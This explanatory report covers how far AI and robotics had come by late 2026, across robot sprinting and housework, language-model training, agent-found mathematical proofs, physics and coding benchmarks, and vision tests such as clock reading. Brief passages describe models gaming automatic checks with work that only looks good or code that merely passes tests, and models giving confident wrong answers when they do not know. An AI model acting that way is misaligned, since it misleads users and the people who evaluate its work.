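# Uneven progress across AI and robotics, and the distance to human-like ability

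## What are the parts of AI and robotics, and what counts as human-like?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that builds systems to do tasks that people do by thinking or perceiving, such as answering questions, writing software and recognising a face. Robotics builds machines that sense the physical world and act in it. The two fields now share many methods, but they have advanced at different rates, and progress within each has also been uneven.

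On 26 August 2026 a humanoid robot called Tiangong Ultra won a 100-metre final in Beijing in 8.64 seconds, faster than Usain Bolt's human record of 9.58, according to Global Times' *Tiangong Ultra resets 100m mark at 8.64s as humanoid robot games close* (2026). The robots collapsed one after another beyond the finish line, and some left on stretchers, according to Xinhua's *Programmed to win, built to push the limits* (2026). Housework is at a much earlier stage. *Can a humanoid robot clean your house?* (Frandino, October 2026) describes a San Francisco company's home-cleaning service as a bet that humanoids can cope with the clutter and unpredictability that earlier automation struggled with. *Home robots can already walk* (Vargas, July 2026) reports that NEO, a household robot from 1X, has hands that sense touch and control their force, but still needs reliable autonomy (the ability to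 work without a person steering it) before it can handle everyday chores.

Software without a body has also progressed unevenly. In 2025 Google's Gemini Deep Think scored 35 points at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal, and later systems have gone well beyond school competitions. Yet the *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), found that the best model read analogue clocks correctly only 50.1% of the time, compared with 90.1% for people.

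### How the systems learn, and how researchers test them

Most of these systems are neural networks, which are programs that turn one set of numbers into another through a long chain of simple arithmetic. The arithmetic uses millions or billions of adjustable values called weights. The input can be the brightness of each pixel in a photograph, or codes for the pieces of words in a sentence. The output can represent a label, the next word, or the force to apply at a robot's elbow.

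Training sets the weights. The computer runs an example through the network, compares the output with the desired one, shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats this an enormous number of times. The network can learn to recognise a cat this way without anyone writing a rule for it. The method depends on computing power and data. A roboticist who blogs as Harimus (2024) explained this in *Common misconceptions about the complexity in robotics vs AI*, for readers who wondered why robots had not kept up with chatbots.

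A foundation model is a large neural network that developers train on broad data, such as much of the text on the internet, and then adapt to particular tasks. Chatbots are built on foundation models. A vision-language-action model extends the idea to robots. It takes in camera images and an instruction in words, such as "put the cup in the sink", and outputs movements. This single network replaces the separate programs for seeing, planning and acting that older robots ran in sequence.

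Researchers compare systems using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. The most common score is the success rate, the share of attempts that succeed. A human baseline is the score people get on the same tasks. A benchmark is saturated when systems score so high that researchers can no longer use it to tell them apart and need a harder one.

Many robot benchmarks run in simulation, where both the robot and its surroundings are software. Simulated trials are cheap and repeatable, and nothing breaks. They also leave out some of what makes a real kitchen difficult, so a score in simulation doesn't measure performance in a real home. BEHAVIOR-1K is a simulated benchmark of 1,000 household activities, drawn from surveys of what people want robots to help with. In its 2025 competition, the best team completed 12.4% of tasks. Stanford HAI's chapter highlights describe this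 as success on 12% of "real household tasks", although the households were simulated.

The winning team's score in the same competition depends heavily on the scoring rule. It was 12.4% when only fully completed tasks counted, and about 26% with credit for the steps completed. Long tasks are hard for robots because each added step is another chance to fail. A robot with a 90% chance of completing each step will finish a ten-step task only about 35% of the time, if the steps fail independently. On RLBench, another simulated benchmark, the best method had reached 89.4% by January 2026, but the benchmark's 18 tasks are short, such as stacking items, and the robot gets 100 demonstrations of each.

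A robot shows transfer when it succeeds with objects, places or tasks that were absent from its training. It may handle a familiar cup in an unfamiliar kitchen but fail with an unfamiliar cup in the laboratory where it learned, so a report of transfer is of little use unless readers know whether the object, place or task was new. Researchers call a test zero-shot when the system gets no further training for the new situation.

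### The parts and their scores

Most of AI and robotics falls into five parts. Locomotion and navigation share a row in the table, though they are different abilities. Locomotion is moving the robot's body, by legs or wheels, and navigation is finding and following a route without collisions.

| Part | What it does | Usual score | What "human level" means on that score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language and reasoning | Reads, writes, solves problems, operates software | Share of questions or tasks completed correctly | The score of a chosen group, such as students or specialists |
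| Vision | Recognises objects and interprets scenes | Share of images labelled or read correctly | The score of people shown the same images |
| Locomotion and navigation | Moves the body; finds and follows a route | Time, distance, falls, collisions | A sporting record, or the crash rate of human drivers |
| Manipulation | Grasps, moves, shapes and assembles objects | Success rate over repeated trials | Often unstated; in effect, success nearly every time |
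| Robot bodies | Supply the joints, motors, hands, sensors and power | Strength, speed, precision, running time | The human body's range on each measure, with no single total |

The humans used for comparison in the last column vary widely in skill. Stanford HAI puts different benchmarks on one chart by dividing the best model's score by the human baseline, so 105% means 5% better than people. On OSWorld, a set of 369 tasks in ordinary desktop software, computer science students solve about 72%. The best model in the report solved 66.3%, or roughly 92% of human level. The same model might have scored far above a baseline set by people who seldom use a computer. The sprint compares robots with Bolt, the fastest man on record. The best robot at the 2025 games took a little over 12 seconds, which is much slower than Bolt but still faster than a great many healthy adults could run.

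Manipulation benchmarks often have no human score for comparison. Stanford HAI's report lists none for RLBench or BEHAVIOR-1K, so readers rely on their own assumption that an adult putting away the shopping hardly ever fails. Physical tasks are hard to score in a standard way, according to the report, because surroundings are unpredictable, laboratories use different hardware, and there are many acceptable ways to do the same task.

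Bodies need a separate row because a robot's failure may lie in its machinery or in its control, and the two need different fixes. Teleoperation, the remote control of a robot by a person, helps to tell them apart. Harimus worked with a cheap shop robot that had no sense of touch. A novice in a virtual-reality headset could do the robot's task within a couple of minutes, while automating the same task with AI was very hard. The robot's body was therefore good enough for the task, but Harimus concedes that this doesn't show it was good enough to learn from, since the novice already had a lifetime of experience touching things.

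### Moravec's paradox

The roboticist Hans Moravec described a gap of this sort decades before any of these systems existed. In *Mind Children* (1988), he wrote that computers could fairly easily reach adult level on intelligence tests or at checkers, but that it was "difficult or impossible to give them the skills of a one-year-old" in perception and mobility. In *The Language Instinct* (1994), the psychologist Steven Pinker summarized the main lesson of thirty-five years of AI research as "the hard problems are easy and the easy problems are hard". The observation is now called Moravec's paradox.

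*Moravec's paradox and its implications* (Erdil, 2024) compares multiplying ten-digit numbers in one's head, which people find hard, with drawing a box around each cat in a photograph, which they find easy. Computers could do the multiplication in the 1950s but matched people on the cats only in the 2010s. This is surprising partly because people notice so little of their own skill. Harimus asks the reader to write out the hand and finger movements needed to pick up a mug of coffee, which is tedious but possible. If the mug is full to the brim, has something sitting on top of it, or is stuck to the table with spilt honey, most of the list needs rewriting, but a person adjusts without thinking about it.

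These statements differ slightly. Pinker claims that whatever is hard for people is easy for machines, and vice versa. Erdil's general version is weaker, that difficulty for people is at best loosely related to difficulty for AI. Moravec's own examples were perception and mobility, but robots can now outrun any human over 100 metres. The gap in 2026 is widest in handling objects, so it is not exactly the one Moravec described. Whether the paradox holds as a general rule is a separate question, and the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan objects in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* that nobody has tested it empirically.

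### Brooks's child-age yardsticks

Rodney Brooks, who headed the computer science and AI laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), turned the same observation into goals for the field. In about 2005, The Scientist's *Artificial Intelligence Marches Forward* reported two of them, the object recognition of a toddler and the manual dexterity of a six-year-old. Brooks said at the time that robots had become "pretty good at navigation" over twenty years but that none manipulated its environment. The full set has four goals, each set at a child's age, and Brooks explains what each involves in *Steps Toward Super Intelligence IV, Things to Work on Now* (2018).

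A two-year-old recognises objects by function as well as looks. The child can recognise a chair with odd legs, judge that a rock is suitable to sit on, and, after seeing one drawing of a giraffe, recognise a photograph, a toy or the living animal. A four-year-old can take turns in conversation, follow an unfamiliar accent in a noisy room, and keep track of several minutes of context. By six, children shape their hand to fit an object while still reaching for it. They can tie shoelaces, eat with chopsticks, fold clothes roughly and pick up a cat safely.

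The social understanding of an eight-year-old includes knowing that other people can hold false beliefs. To test this, psychologists have a child watch as someone sees a toy in box A and leaves the room. The experimenter then moves the toy to box B and asks the child where that person will look for it when they return. A child who answers "box A" has separated what the person believes from what is true.

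Brooks's dexterity goal required a robot to work in a new environment with objects it had not encountered before. In 2018 Brooks knew of no robot that could do any of the six-year-old's tasks under those conditions. The goal therefore tests whether skills transfer, as well as dexterity. Brooks also treated each ability separately, which was an early way to describe the gap ability by ability and is more informative than a single verdict on whether machines are "as smart as" people.

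The ages are deliberately loose measurements. Brooks offers no formal definition and rejects performance tests because a machine can perform well on one occasion without being generally competent. He wants the judges to be informed people who have spent a long time with both the system and children of the right age. This guards against tricks and narrow training, but if two judges disagree, there is no score to settle it.

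Machines also do not acquire abilities in the order children do. *The Philosophical Foundations of Growing AI Like A Child* (2025) reports that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, came near human performance at understanding other people's intentions, which children usually can't do before six or seven. It failed badly at working out how a scene looks from someone else's position, which some children can do at three. Newer models may well pass both tests, but the example still shows the problem with giving a machine a mental age. A seven-year-old who understands intentions can almost certainly do what a three-year-old can, but we can't assume the same of a machine.

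### Three claims that often run together

Reports of progress tend not to distinguish between an improvement in one part of AI or robotics, a machine that can do a job, and a machine with general human-like ability, though each requires separate evidence.

Component progress is improvement on one ability, measured by itself. A better score on a sound test is enough to establish it. The drop in running time from over 12 seconds to 8.64 in a year is component progress in locomotion. The collapses after the finish line do not change that, because the clock measures only the running.

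Doing a job takes more than doing a single task, since a job has many parts and someone has to deal with whatever goes wrong between them. Stanford HAI reports that Figure 02, a humanoid robot from the American company Figure AI, worked for 11 months at a BMW plant in South Carolina and loaded more than 90,000 parts. Loading parts is one task on the line, and a person in the same post would also sort out a jam or a wrong delivery. Radiology suggests that even being able to do every task in a job may not be enough to do the job. According to a 2025 comment on the programmer Simon Willison's blog, there seems to be no identified task at which human radiologists still beat AI, yet the radiology workforce is growing.

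A machine can also do a job without being very human-like. A dishwasher, for example, cleans dishes without hands. Waymo's driverless taxis made around 450,000 trips a week in late 2025, mostly in good weather and with people off-site who could take over. Although the taxis still cannot carry a passenger's suitcase upstairs, they come much closer to doing a whole job than any household robot has.

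General human-like ability is the capacity to do, and quickly learn, the wide range of mental and physical tasks that an ordinary person can. Some researchers would leave out the physical tasks. *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment* (2026) argues that a system could be intelligent with no knowledge of the physical world, and that it could in theory gain physical intuition without a body, though a body would make this much easier. But even an intelligent system that reasons better than any person might lack general human-like ability, because ordinary people also cook, dress and carry things.

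How efficiently a system learns new tasks matters as much as the range of tasks it can do, and specific tests of generality try to measure this. Suppose a robot has folded ten thousand shirts without a mistake but needs a thousand demonstrations before it can fold a towel. Its manipulation has improved, and a commercial laundry might well use it, but it learns far less efficiently than a six-year-old who can fold a shirt and needs to see a towel folded only once or twice.

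## How far have language, reasoning and computer work come?

AI is most advanced in language, reasoning and software work, especially where a computer can check the answer. Much of this pattern comes from how developers train the models.

### How developers train a language model

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a stretch of text, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. In pretraining, the first stage of training, the computer runs real documents through the model and adjusts the weights to raise the probability of each token that actually came next. The penalty for each token is the negative natural logarithm of that probability, so it is about 0.1 if the model gave the right token a 90% chance and about 4.6 if it gave it a 1% chance. Because the text already contains the right answers, nobody has to label anything,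 and developers can train on trillions of tokens.

Predicting text well takes more than grammar, because a model that can do arithmetic will predict the last line of a worked sum better than one that can't. Pretraining therefore produces broad knowledge and some skill at reasoning. But the model still only continues text in a plausible way, so it may follow a question with another question. Developers then train it on examples of good answers and on people's judgements about which of two answers is better.

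The next stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model makes attempts, a program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring behaviour more likely. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, learned to reason with a version called GRPO. Stanford HAI describes GRPO as comparing groups of the model's outputs against preset rules. Suppose the model makes eight attempts at a mathematics problem and two are right. If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. GRPO subtracts the average from each score and divides by the standard deviation, so a right attempt gets +1.73 and a wrong one gets −0.58. Training then makes the tokens in the right attempts more likely and those in the wrong attempts less likely.

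The model doesn't need written solutions to copy. Over many problems, it learns to work at length, check its intermediate results and drop approaches that fail, because attempts that do these things succeed more often. But if all eight attempts at a problem fail, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from that problem. The method therefore works only if the model already succeeds sometimes after pretraining.

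Developers also give the model tools. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as a language model combined with a harness, the software that gives it access to tools. The model writes a command, such as a web search or a short program. The harness runs it and adds the result to the text the model reads, and the model writes its next command. This loop can go on for a very long time. Anthropic reports that an unreleased version of its Claude model found a new bound in work on the Riemann zeta function, which mathematicians use to study prime numbers. The model took two sessions and produced 31 million tokens of output, roughly the length of 250 novels.

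Agents can also work in teams. Quanta Magazine reported that in September 2026 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, announced that 10,000 agents had settled the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. The agents proved that the standard equations for flowing fluids can "blow up", meaning that a quantity in them becomes infinite.

Mathematics and programming suit this kind of training because a program can check the results. It can compare a number with the known answer or run software against its tests, and repeat this millions of times without a person. No such program exists for a legal brief or a business plan, so developers must rely on ratings from people or other models. These ratings are less consistent, and a model can sometimes score well with work that only looks good. Automatic checks reward only what they measure, so a model can also score well with code that passes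 every test but that nobody wants to keep.

### Proofs that a computer has checked

The strongest mathematical results of 2026 came with proofs in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. A person or model writing a Lean proof spells out every step in enough detail for a small program called a kernel to check it.

On 2 December 2026 Anthropic released a solution to the invariant subspace problem, which had been open for decades. The problem concerns operators, which are linear rules that send each point of a space to another point. In a space with finitely many dimensions and complex coordinates, every operator has at least one line through the origin that it maps into itself. Mathematicians wanted to know whether something similar holds in an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space, where lengths and angles still make sense. More exactly, they considered operators that are bounded, which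 means that they never stretch a vector by more than some fixed factor. Must every such operator map some closed subspace into itself, other than the zero point and the whole space? (A closed subspace contains all its own limit points.)

The answer is no, because an internal Claude model built an operator that has no such subspace. In the 1980s the mathematicians Per Enflo and Charles Read had found operators of this kind in Banach spaces, where vectors have lengths but there need not be angles between them, but the Hilbert case remained open. The new paper is five pages long, and Antipov (2026) titled a Russian news report about it *5 страниц против столетия исследований* ("five pages against a century of research").

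A kernel guarantees that the proof establishes the statement in the file, but not that the statement is the one mathematicians had in mind. Computational Complexity's *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* (2026), a post on a long-running blog by two computer scientists, points out that somebody may have coded the theorem wrongly. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026) looked for this error. The auditors rebuilt the proof in isolation, ran it through three separate checkers, and unpacked the definitions to confirm that they describe a Hilbert space and not merely a Banach space. They also removed "closed" from the statement, which makes it false, and the proof stopped working, as it should. The mathematician Cătălin Badea has since published a step-by-step explanation for human readers.

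The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October 2026 mattered more to computer scientists. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether any choice of values for a set of yes-or-no variables meets every condition in a list. Each condition requires at least one of three variables to have the value stated for it. Trying every choice takes $2^n$ steps for $n$ variables, so each extra variable doubles the work. Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed in 1999 that exponential growth is unavoidable, meaning that for some constant $c > 0$, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least about $2^{cn}$ steps.

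OpenAI's model found an algorithm that breaks this limit. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) gives its running time as $2^{O(n \log\log n/\sqrt{\log n})}$, apart from a much smaller factor. The exponent divided by $n$ is proportional to $\log\log n/\sqrt{\log n}$, which shrinks towards zero as $n$ grows and so eventually drops below any positive constant $c$.

Several independent pieces of evidence support the result. OpenAI supplied a Lean proof. Anthropic's paper, *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), has another, and its core algorithm came from a Claude model that worked without human input and wrote 14 million tokens. Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali posted simpler proofs within days, and a month later *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) gave an even simpler one. OpenAI also arranged for Impagliazzo and Paturi themselves to study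 the proof, along with Ryan Williams, another specialist.

The refutation doesn't give anyone a faster way to solve 3-SAT problems in practice. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated from OpenAI's paper that the algorithm tries every possibility unless the input has at least $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses (the conditions to be satisfied). That number has more than 39,000 digits, and no computer could store such an input. Szeider also confirmed that the Lean statement expresses the intended result, with a slightly weaker bound. The refutation doesn't provide a faster method for the travelling salesman problem either. Its importance is theoretical. Researchers had used the hypothesis to argue that many other problems are hard, and those arguments no longer hold, though their conclusions may still be true.

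Famous successes are also a selected sample. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems, and Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) compared that day's work with three decades of progress in theoretical computer science. But the company had given its model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), so the model solved about 9% of them and failed on the rest. No human mathematician could come near that success rate on a list of open problems, and OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that the average result took only as much computing power as about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro.

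Understanding the proofs takes longer than producing them. Even experts found most of the October papers hard to read, and OpenAI's announcement of the 3-SAT result, *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, describes such manuscripts as "a form of raw research data". The company asked outside specialists to organise groups to work through them.

### Research calculations in physics

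Lean can check a proof automatically, but most scientific work can't be checked that way. Chandra and colleagues asked experts in theoretical physics for 50 unpublished problems from current research, with answers that were hard to guess. They made nearly every answer a number or a list of numbers so that a program could grade it.

In one problem, an agent has to find the width of the disturbances that form just above a flat plate when a fluid flows over it. The agent must simulate the flow in three dimensions, extract the velocities at the right height and measure the pattern. In another, it has to adapt a published calculation about black holes from five dimensions to four, which took an author of the original paper about a day. Two of the weaker agents found the right paper but used its five-dimensional formulas unchanged.

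Chandra and colleagues ran each of five agents once with web search and once without it. All of them could write and run programs.

| Model | Solved with web search (of 50) | Solved without (of 50) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 | 46 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 | 46 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | 31 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27 | 25 |
| GLM 5.3 | 21 | 26 |

GPT-6 Astra's run with web search cost about 116 dollars, or a little over 2 dollars a problem. The model failed only on a puzzle that required finding an equation to produce a given curve, which no other model solved either. The graders had at first marked several more of its answers wrong, but when they checked with the experts, the experts found subtle errors in their own solutions, and the model had been right in each of those cases.

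Each model was run only once with the web and once without, so a gap of two or three problems could be chance. GLM 5.3 did better without the web largely because, in its run with the web, it made a sign error early in a set of linked problems. The small differences between the columns still suggest that the models have memorised much of the physics literature, since many problems depend on formulas from papers that the agents could not look up without the web.

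The test covers the late part of a physicist's work. Chandra and colleagues call these "turn-the-crank" problems, in which known techniques extend a known result. Before that, somebody has to construct a theory, find a good question about it, and turn the question into something a person can compute. In the experience of Chandra and colleagues, which they admit they can't quantify, agents tend to propose dull problems and are poor at switching to an easier but equally interesting one when they get stuck.

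The benchmark *PHYRD* (2026) starts from the premise that a correct numerical answer alone doesn't make a derivation valid. It has 63 problems on deriving published results and 43 on working out what happens under changed conditions. The remaining failures include missing arguments as well as algebra mistakes.

### Work on a computer

A program can often check an agent's office work, even though such work rarely ends in a single number. In OSWorld, which tests agents on ordinary desktop software, the agent sees the screen and controls the mouse and keyboard. When it finishes, a script checks the state of the machine, for example whether a spreadsheet now holds the right values. By Stanford HAI's April 2026 report, the best success rate had risen from about 12% to 66.3%. An agent that fails one time in three still needs somebody to check its work. But the 66.3% figure predates the strongest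 current models, including GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, so it probably understates what agents can do in December 2026.

Progress has been just as fast where agents type commands instead of clicking. Agents' success rate on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, rose from 20% in 2025 to 77.3%, according to *Inside the AI Index* (Lynch, 2026). Over two years, agents went from solving 15% of a set of cybersecurity problems to solving 93%.

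Most coding benchmarks run an agent's code against automatic tests. FrontierCode 2.0, which the software company Cognition launched in October 2026, instead assesses whether the person who maintains a shared piece of software would accept the agent's change into the official version.

This standard is higher because a maintainer has to live with the code afterwards. Suppose an agent fixes a fault in how a program reads dates. The tests pass, but the agent has written a new date reader when the project already had one, and has reformatted forty unrelated files. Many maintainers would send that back. They also care whether the next programmer can follow the code and whether it fits the project's design, which a test suite doesn't measure.

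Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% on FrontierCode 2.0, the best result in the comparison that Anthropic published with the model in November 2026. A programmer can use an agent at that level every day if somebody reviews its code, but it is still far from writing changes that a project could accept without review.

### Guessing when the answer is unknown

A person who doesn't know a fact can say so. Language models often produce a confident wrong answer instead. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures this with a set of factual questions called AA-Omniscience. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of guesses among the questions a model could not answer correctly, or

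wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + refusals to answer).

Leading models differ widely in how often they guess when they don't know the answer. In late October 2026, Artificial Analysis reported rates of 4% for Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 50% for Claude Opus 5.5. In November it reported 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra. Gemini 4 Argon almost always held back when it lacked the answer, so language models can avoid frequent guessing.

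The hallucination rate is the share of questions a model doesn't answer correctly for which it gives a false answer instead of declining. It is not the share of all answers that are false. Suppose two models each face 1,000 questions. The first answers 700 correctly and gives false answers to 59% of the rest, or 177 questions. The second answers only 400 correctly and gives false answers to 50% of the rest, or 300 questions. The second has a lower hallucination rate but gives more false answers. A model that declined every question would have a rate of zero but be useless, so readers also need the share of correct answers.

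Training rewards models for guessing. If a right answer earns 1 point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn 0, a guess with a 20% chance of being right scores 0.2 points on average, more than admitting ignorance. If a wrong answer loses a point instead, the same guess averages −0.6, and the model scores higher by saying "I don't know". Developers can choose the second rule, but they have to decide how large the penalty should be, and a heavy one can make a model decline questions it would have answered correctly.

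Guessing is a more serious weakness in some uses than in others. In mathematics, a proof checker will reject a bad guess, but a false date in a biography or an invented court case in a legal brief goes unnoticed unless somebody looks it up.

### Faulty and worn-out tests

Some benchmark questions are invalid, for example because they are ambiguous or the answer key is wrong. Stanford HAI cites a review of nine widely used benchmarks that found the share of invalid questions ranged from 2% on the mathematics part of MMLU, a broad exam, to 42% on GSM8K, a collection of school-level word problems.

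Stanford HAI presents the 42% as an error rate for GSM8K, but the axis of its chart is labelled "Precision@50", which normally means the share of the first 50 items flagged by a detection method that were flagged correctly. If it means that here, 42% of the 50 most suspicious questions were invalid, and the share in the whole test is probably much lower.

Even a few errors in a test's answer key matter once scores are high. If 5% of the key is wrong, a flawless model will score about 95%, and a model that scores 98% has probably memorised some of the mistakes. On the physics problems, too, GPT-6 Astra would have lost marks for correct work if Chandra and colleagues had not gone back to the experts.

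Models can memorise answers when test questions end up in their training data, a problem researchers call contamination. Developers may also tune a model to a particular ranking. Meta faced criticism in 2025 for entering specially adapted versions of its Llama 4 model on a public leaderboard and for possibly training on test data, though the company disputed this. Stanford HAI notes that outside testers have sometimes measured lower scores than developers reported.

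More often, good tests become saturated. On Humanity's Last Exam, a test designed to be hard for AI, the leading models gained 30 percentage points in a single year. In tax, mortgage processing, corporate finance and legal reasoning, models scored between 60% and 90%, and as few as 3 points separated the top 15 on a single test. The physics collection was already nearly saturated for GPT-6 Astra when it came out in October 2026, although it still clearly separates the weaker models.

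## How well do machines see?

Programs came close to a perfect score on the main test of image recognition more than ten years ago. In the ImageNet challenge, a yearly contest that began in 2010, programs learned from about 1.2 million labelled photographs and then sorted new ones into 1,000 categories. A program could offer five labels for each photograph and made an error only if none was right. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton entered a neural network with an error rate of 15.3%, compared with 26.2% for the next-best entry, and most of the field soon switched to neural networks. By 2015 a network from Microsoft had an error rate of 3.6%, below the 5.1% usually cited for people.

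The human figure came from one person, the researcher Andrej Karpathy, who practised on 500 images and then labelled 1,500. A second volunteer had a 12% error rate. More than a hundred of the categories are dog breeds, which most people can't tell apart, so part of the machines' advantage was knowledge of the categories rather than better vision. Still, Stanford HAI counts ImageNet among the tests on which AI meets or exceeds human level, which is fair for naming the main object in a photograph.

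### How a model reads an image

Chatbots that accept pictures write text about them instead of choosing from a fixed list of labels. They first cut the image into small squares called patches. With patches 16 pixels wide, a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels makes 14 rows of 14, or 196 patches. Each patch has 256 pixels with three colour values apiece, so it starts as 768 numbers. A network called a vision encoder turns these into a new list of numbers that also reflects where the patch is and what surrounds it. A patch of black rubber next to a car door therefore gets a different list from one next to a trouser leg.

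Another layer converts each list to the length that the language model uses for pieces of words. In Qwen3.8-27B, an open model that Alibaba's Qwen team released in August 2026, that length is 5,120 numbers. The language model then processes the lists as tokens, in one sequence with the words of the question. An earlier model in the family can take about 256,000 tokens of mixed text, images and video, according to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025).

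Video uses up tokens quickly. For videos of an hour or so, Qwen recommends a budget of 224,000 tokens, which covers about 470 million pixels. The software samples two frames a second by default, so an hour comes to 7,200 frames. That leaves about 65,000 pixels for each frame, which is roughly 255 pixels square. Small print is illegible at that size, and anything that begins and ends within half a second may fall between two frames.

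The image also goes through the encoder only once. *An Exam for Active Observers* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with human sight, in which the eyes keep moving and where they look next depends on what the person has just seen. A model can shift its attention among the tokens it has, but if the encoder has blurred the gap between two lines, more thinking won't recover it unless the model has a tool to crop and enlarge the picture.

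### Strong and weak skills

Besides naming objects, AI is good at segmentation, which means marking which pixels belong to an object, and at tracking, which means following the object from frame to frame. Meta's 2023 Segment Anything model could outline almost any object a user clicked on, and its 2024 successor could also follow the object through a video. More general models are gaining these skills too. Stanford HAI describes a Google DeepMind study in which Veo 3, a video generator, could segment objects and find their edges without training for either task, though specialised models were still better at most such tasks.

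Models also read documents well, with some exceptions. On the March 2026 leaderboard of *OCRBench v2*, a test of reading text in images, the top three systems scored between 92 and 94 on extracting specific information but only between 26 and 41 on parsing, which means reproducing a page's structure, such as its tables and formulas. Qwen3.8-27B scored 91.1 in August on OmniDocBench, a different parsing test, so scores depend heavily on the choice of documents and the scoring rule.

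A high score on questions about pictures doesn't always mean that a model sees well. By February 2026 the best model scored 88.2% on MMMU, a set of university-level questions with diagrams and charts, and the best human experts scored 88.6%. But *BabyVision* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier finding that a model could score 42.9% on MMMU without the pictures.

Models are weaker at counting, at judging how things are arranged in space, and at following events in video. On Epoch AI's *SpatialViz-Bench*, which includes problems such as imagining a shape rotated or folded, people score about 82% and models score far lower. On Video-MMMU, a test that uses educational videos, human experts improved by 33.1 percentage points after watching. GPT-4o improved the most of any model, by 15.6 points, and about a third of the models did worse after watching. GPT-4o dates from 2024, though,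 and newer models may learn more from a video.

### Reading clocks

ClockBench tests clock reading, a skill most adults find trivial. It has 180 clocks and four questions about each, for 720 questions in all. According to ClockBench's *Visual Reasoning Benchmark* page, a model has to read the time, add or subtract a given amount, turn one hand by a given angle, and convert the time to other time zones. Some of the clocks show impossible times, such as the hour hand exactly on 3 with the minute hand on 6, and the model has to notice this. There are 37 of these clocks, according to The Decoder's *Even the best AI models can't reliably read the clock*.

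The best model scored 13.3% when the benchmark came out in 2025. GPT-5.4 scored the 50.1% already mentioned, about 40 percentage points below people, according to Stanford HAI's April 2026 report. (The report also gives this score as 50.6%.) When people misread a clock, their median error was three minutes, while the models' median errors ranged from about one to three hours.

Longer reasoning didn't help earlier models. On an older ClockBench leaderboard, the ordinary version of the largest Qwen3-VL model read 39.4% of clocks correctly, and the version that reasons at length read 14.4%. GPT-5's chat version read 32.8%, and GPT-5 Pro, which reasons for much longer, read 11.1%. This suggests that the models had trouble seeing the hands rather than working out the time from them.

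All these scores predate GPT-6.2 Astra, Gemini 4 and Claude Fable 5.2, so they don't show whether the best models of December 2026 still misread clocks. Targeted training can raise scores a lot. On a different clock test in *State Beyond Appearance* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro was within one minute of the right time on 22.0% of clocks. A far smaller open model scored 16.8% before targeted training and 67.2% after.

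A model may learn to read only the kinds of clock it trained on. Stanford HAI reports a study in which models trained on 5,000 synthetic clock images improved on familiar styles but not on real photographs, distorted dials or clocks with thinner hands. A preprint of the study, *Have Multimodal Large Language Models (MLLMs) Really Learned to Tell the Time* (2025), by Fu, González and colleagues, describes a smaller experiment. They tested GPT-4.1 on 150 clock times in each of three styles, trained it on 300 more clocks from each style, and tested it again.

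| Style of clock | Average error before training | Average error after training |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.9 minutes | 0.6 minutes |
| Distorted dial | 23.0 minutes | 13.1 minutes |
| Thin hands with arrowheads | 62.1 minutes | 48.2 minutes |

Even with thin-handed clocks in its training, the model was off by 48 minutes on average. Fu and colleagues found that it often mixed up the hands. Before training, it did so on 45 of the 144 thin-handed clocks they could classify, and its average error was 2.8 hours on those 45 and 15 minutes on the other 99. The model probably relied on thickness to tell the hands apart, because it could see a thin hand by itself almost as well as an ordinary one. When Fu and colleagues showed it a single hand and asked which mark it pointed to, its average error was 8.1 degrees for a thin hand and 6.5 for an ordinary one.

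Another cause may be the length of the hands. According to *How AIs Fail at Reading Clocks*, models read a pointer almost perfectly when its tip reaches the labels and much worse when it stops short, as an hour hand usually does. Models are likely to have the same trouble with pressure gauges and speedometers.

### Puzzles that children can do

Some researchers test models on children's puzzles, because these depend on sight more than on knowledge. Chen and colleagues based their test, BabyVision, on textbooks for children under 12 and standard tests of visual development. They chose about 100 sample images, searched the internet for similar ones, and discarded any that required much reading or cultural knowledge. Two experts had to agree on each answer. The test has 388 questions of 22 types, in four groups: telling similar shapes apart, following lines, understanding space, and working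 out patterns.

Sixteen adults with university degrees took the whole test and averaged 94.1%. Among the models, Gemini 3 Pro Preview scored highest with 49.7%. GPT-5.2 scored 34.4%, and Claude 4.5 Opus scored 14.2%. The hardest task for the models was counting stacked blocks when some are hidden behind others. The best model got 20.5% of these right, and the adults got all of them.

In one puzzle, three winding lines connect a plastic cup, a newspaper and an apple core to bins of different colours. Gemini swapped the bins for the cup and the apple core because it switched lines where they crossed. In another puzzle, Gemini had to find the piece missing from a pattern. It described one option as having a "shoulder" and another as having a narrow "neck", and chose the wrong one. Chen and colleagues think the models lose the exact outline of shapes when they turn them into words, whereas people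 compare the shapes directly.

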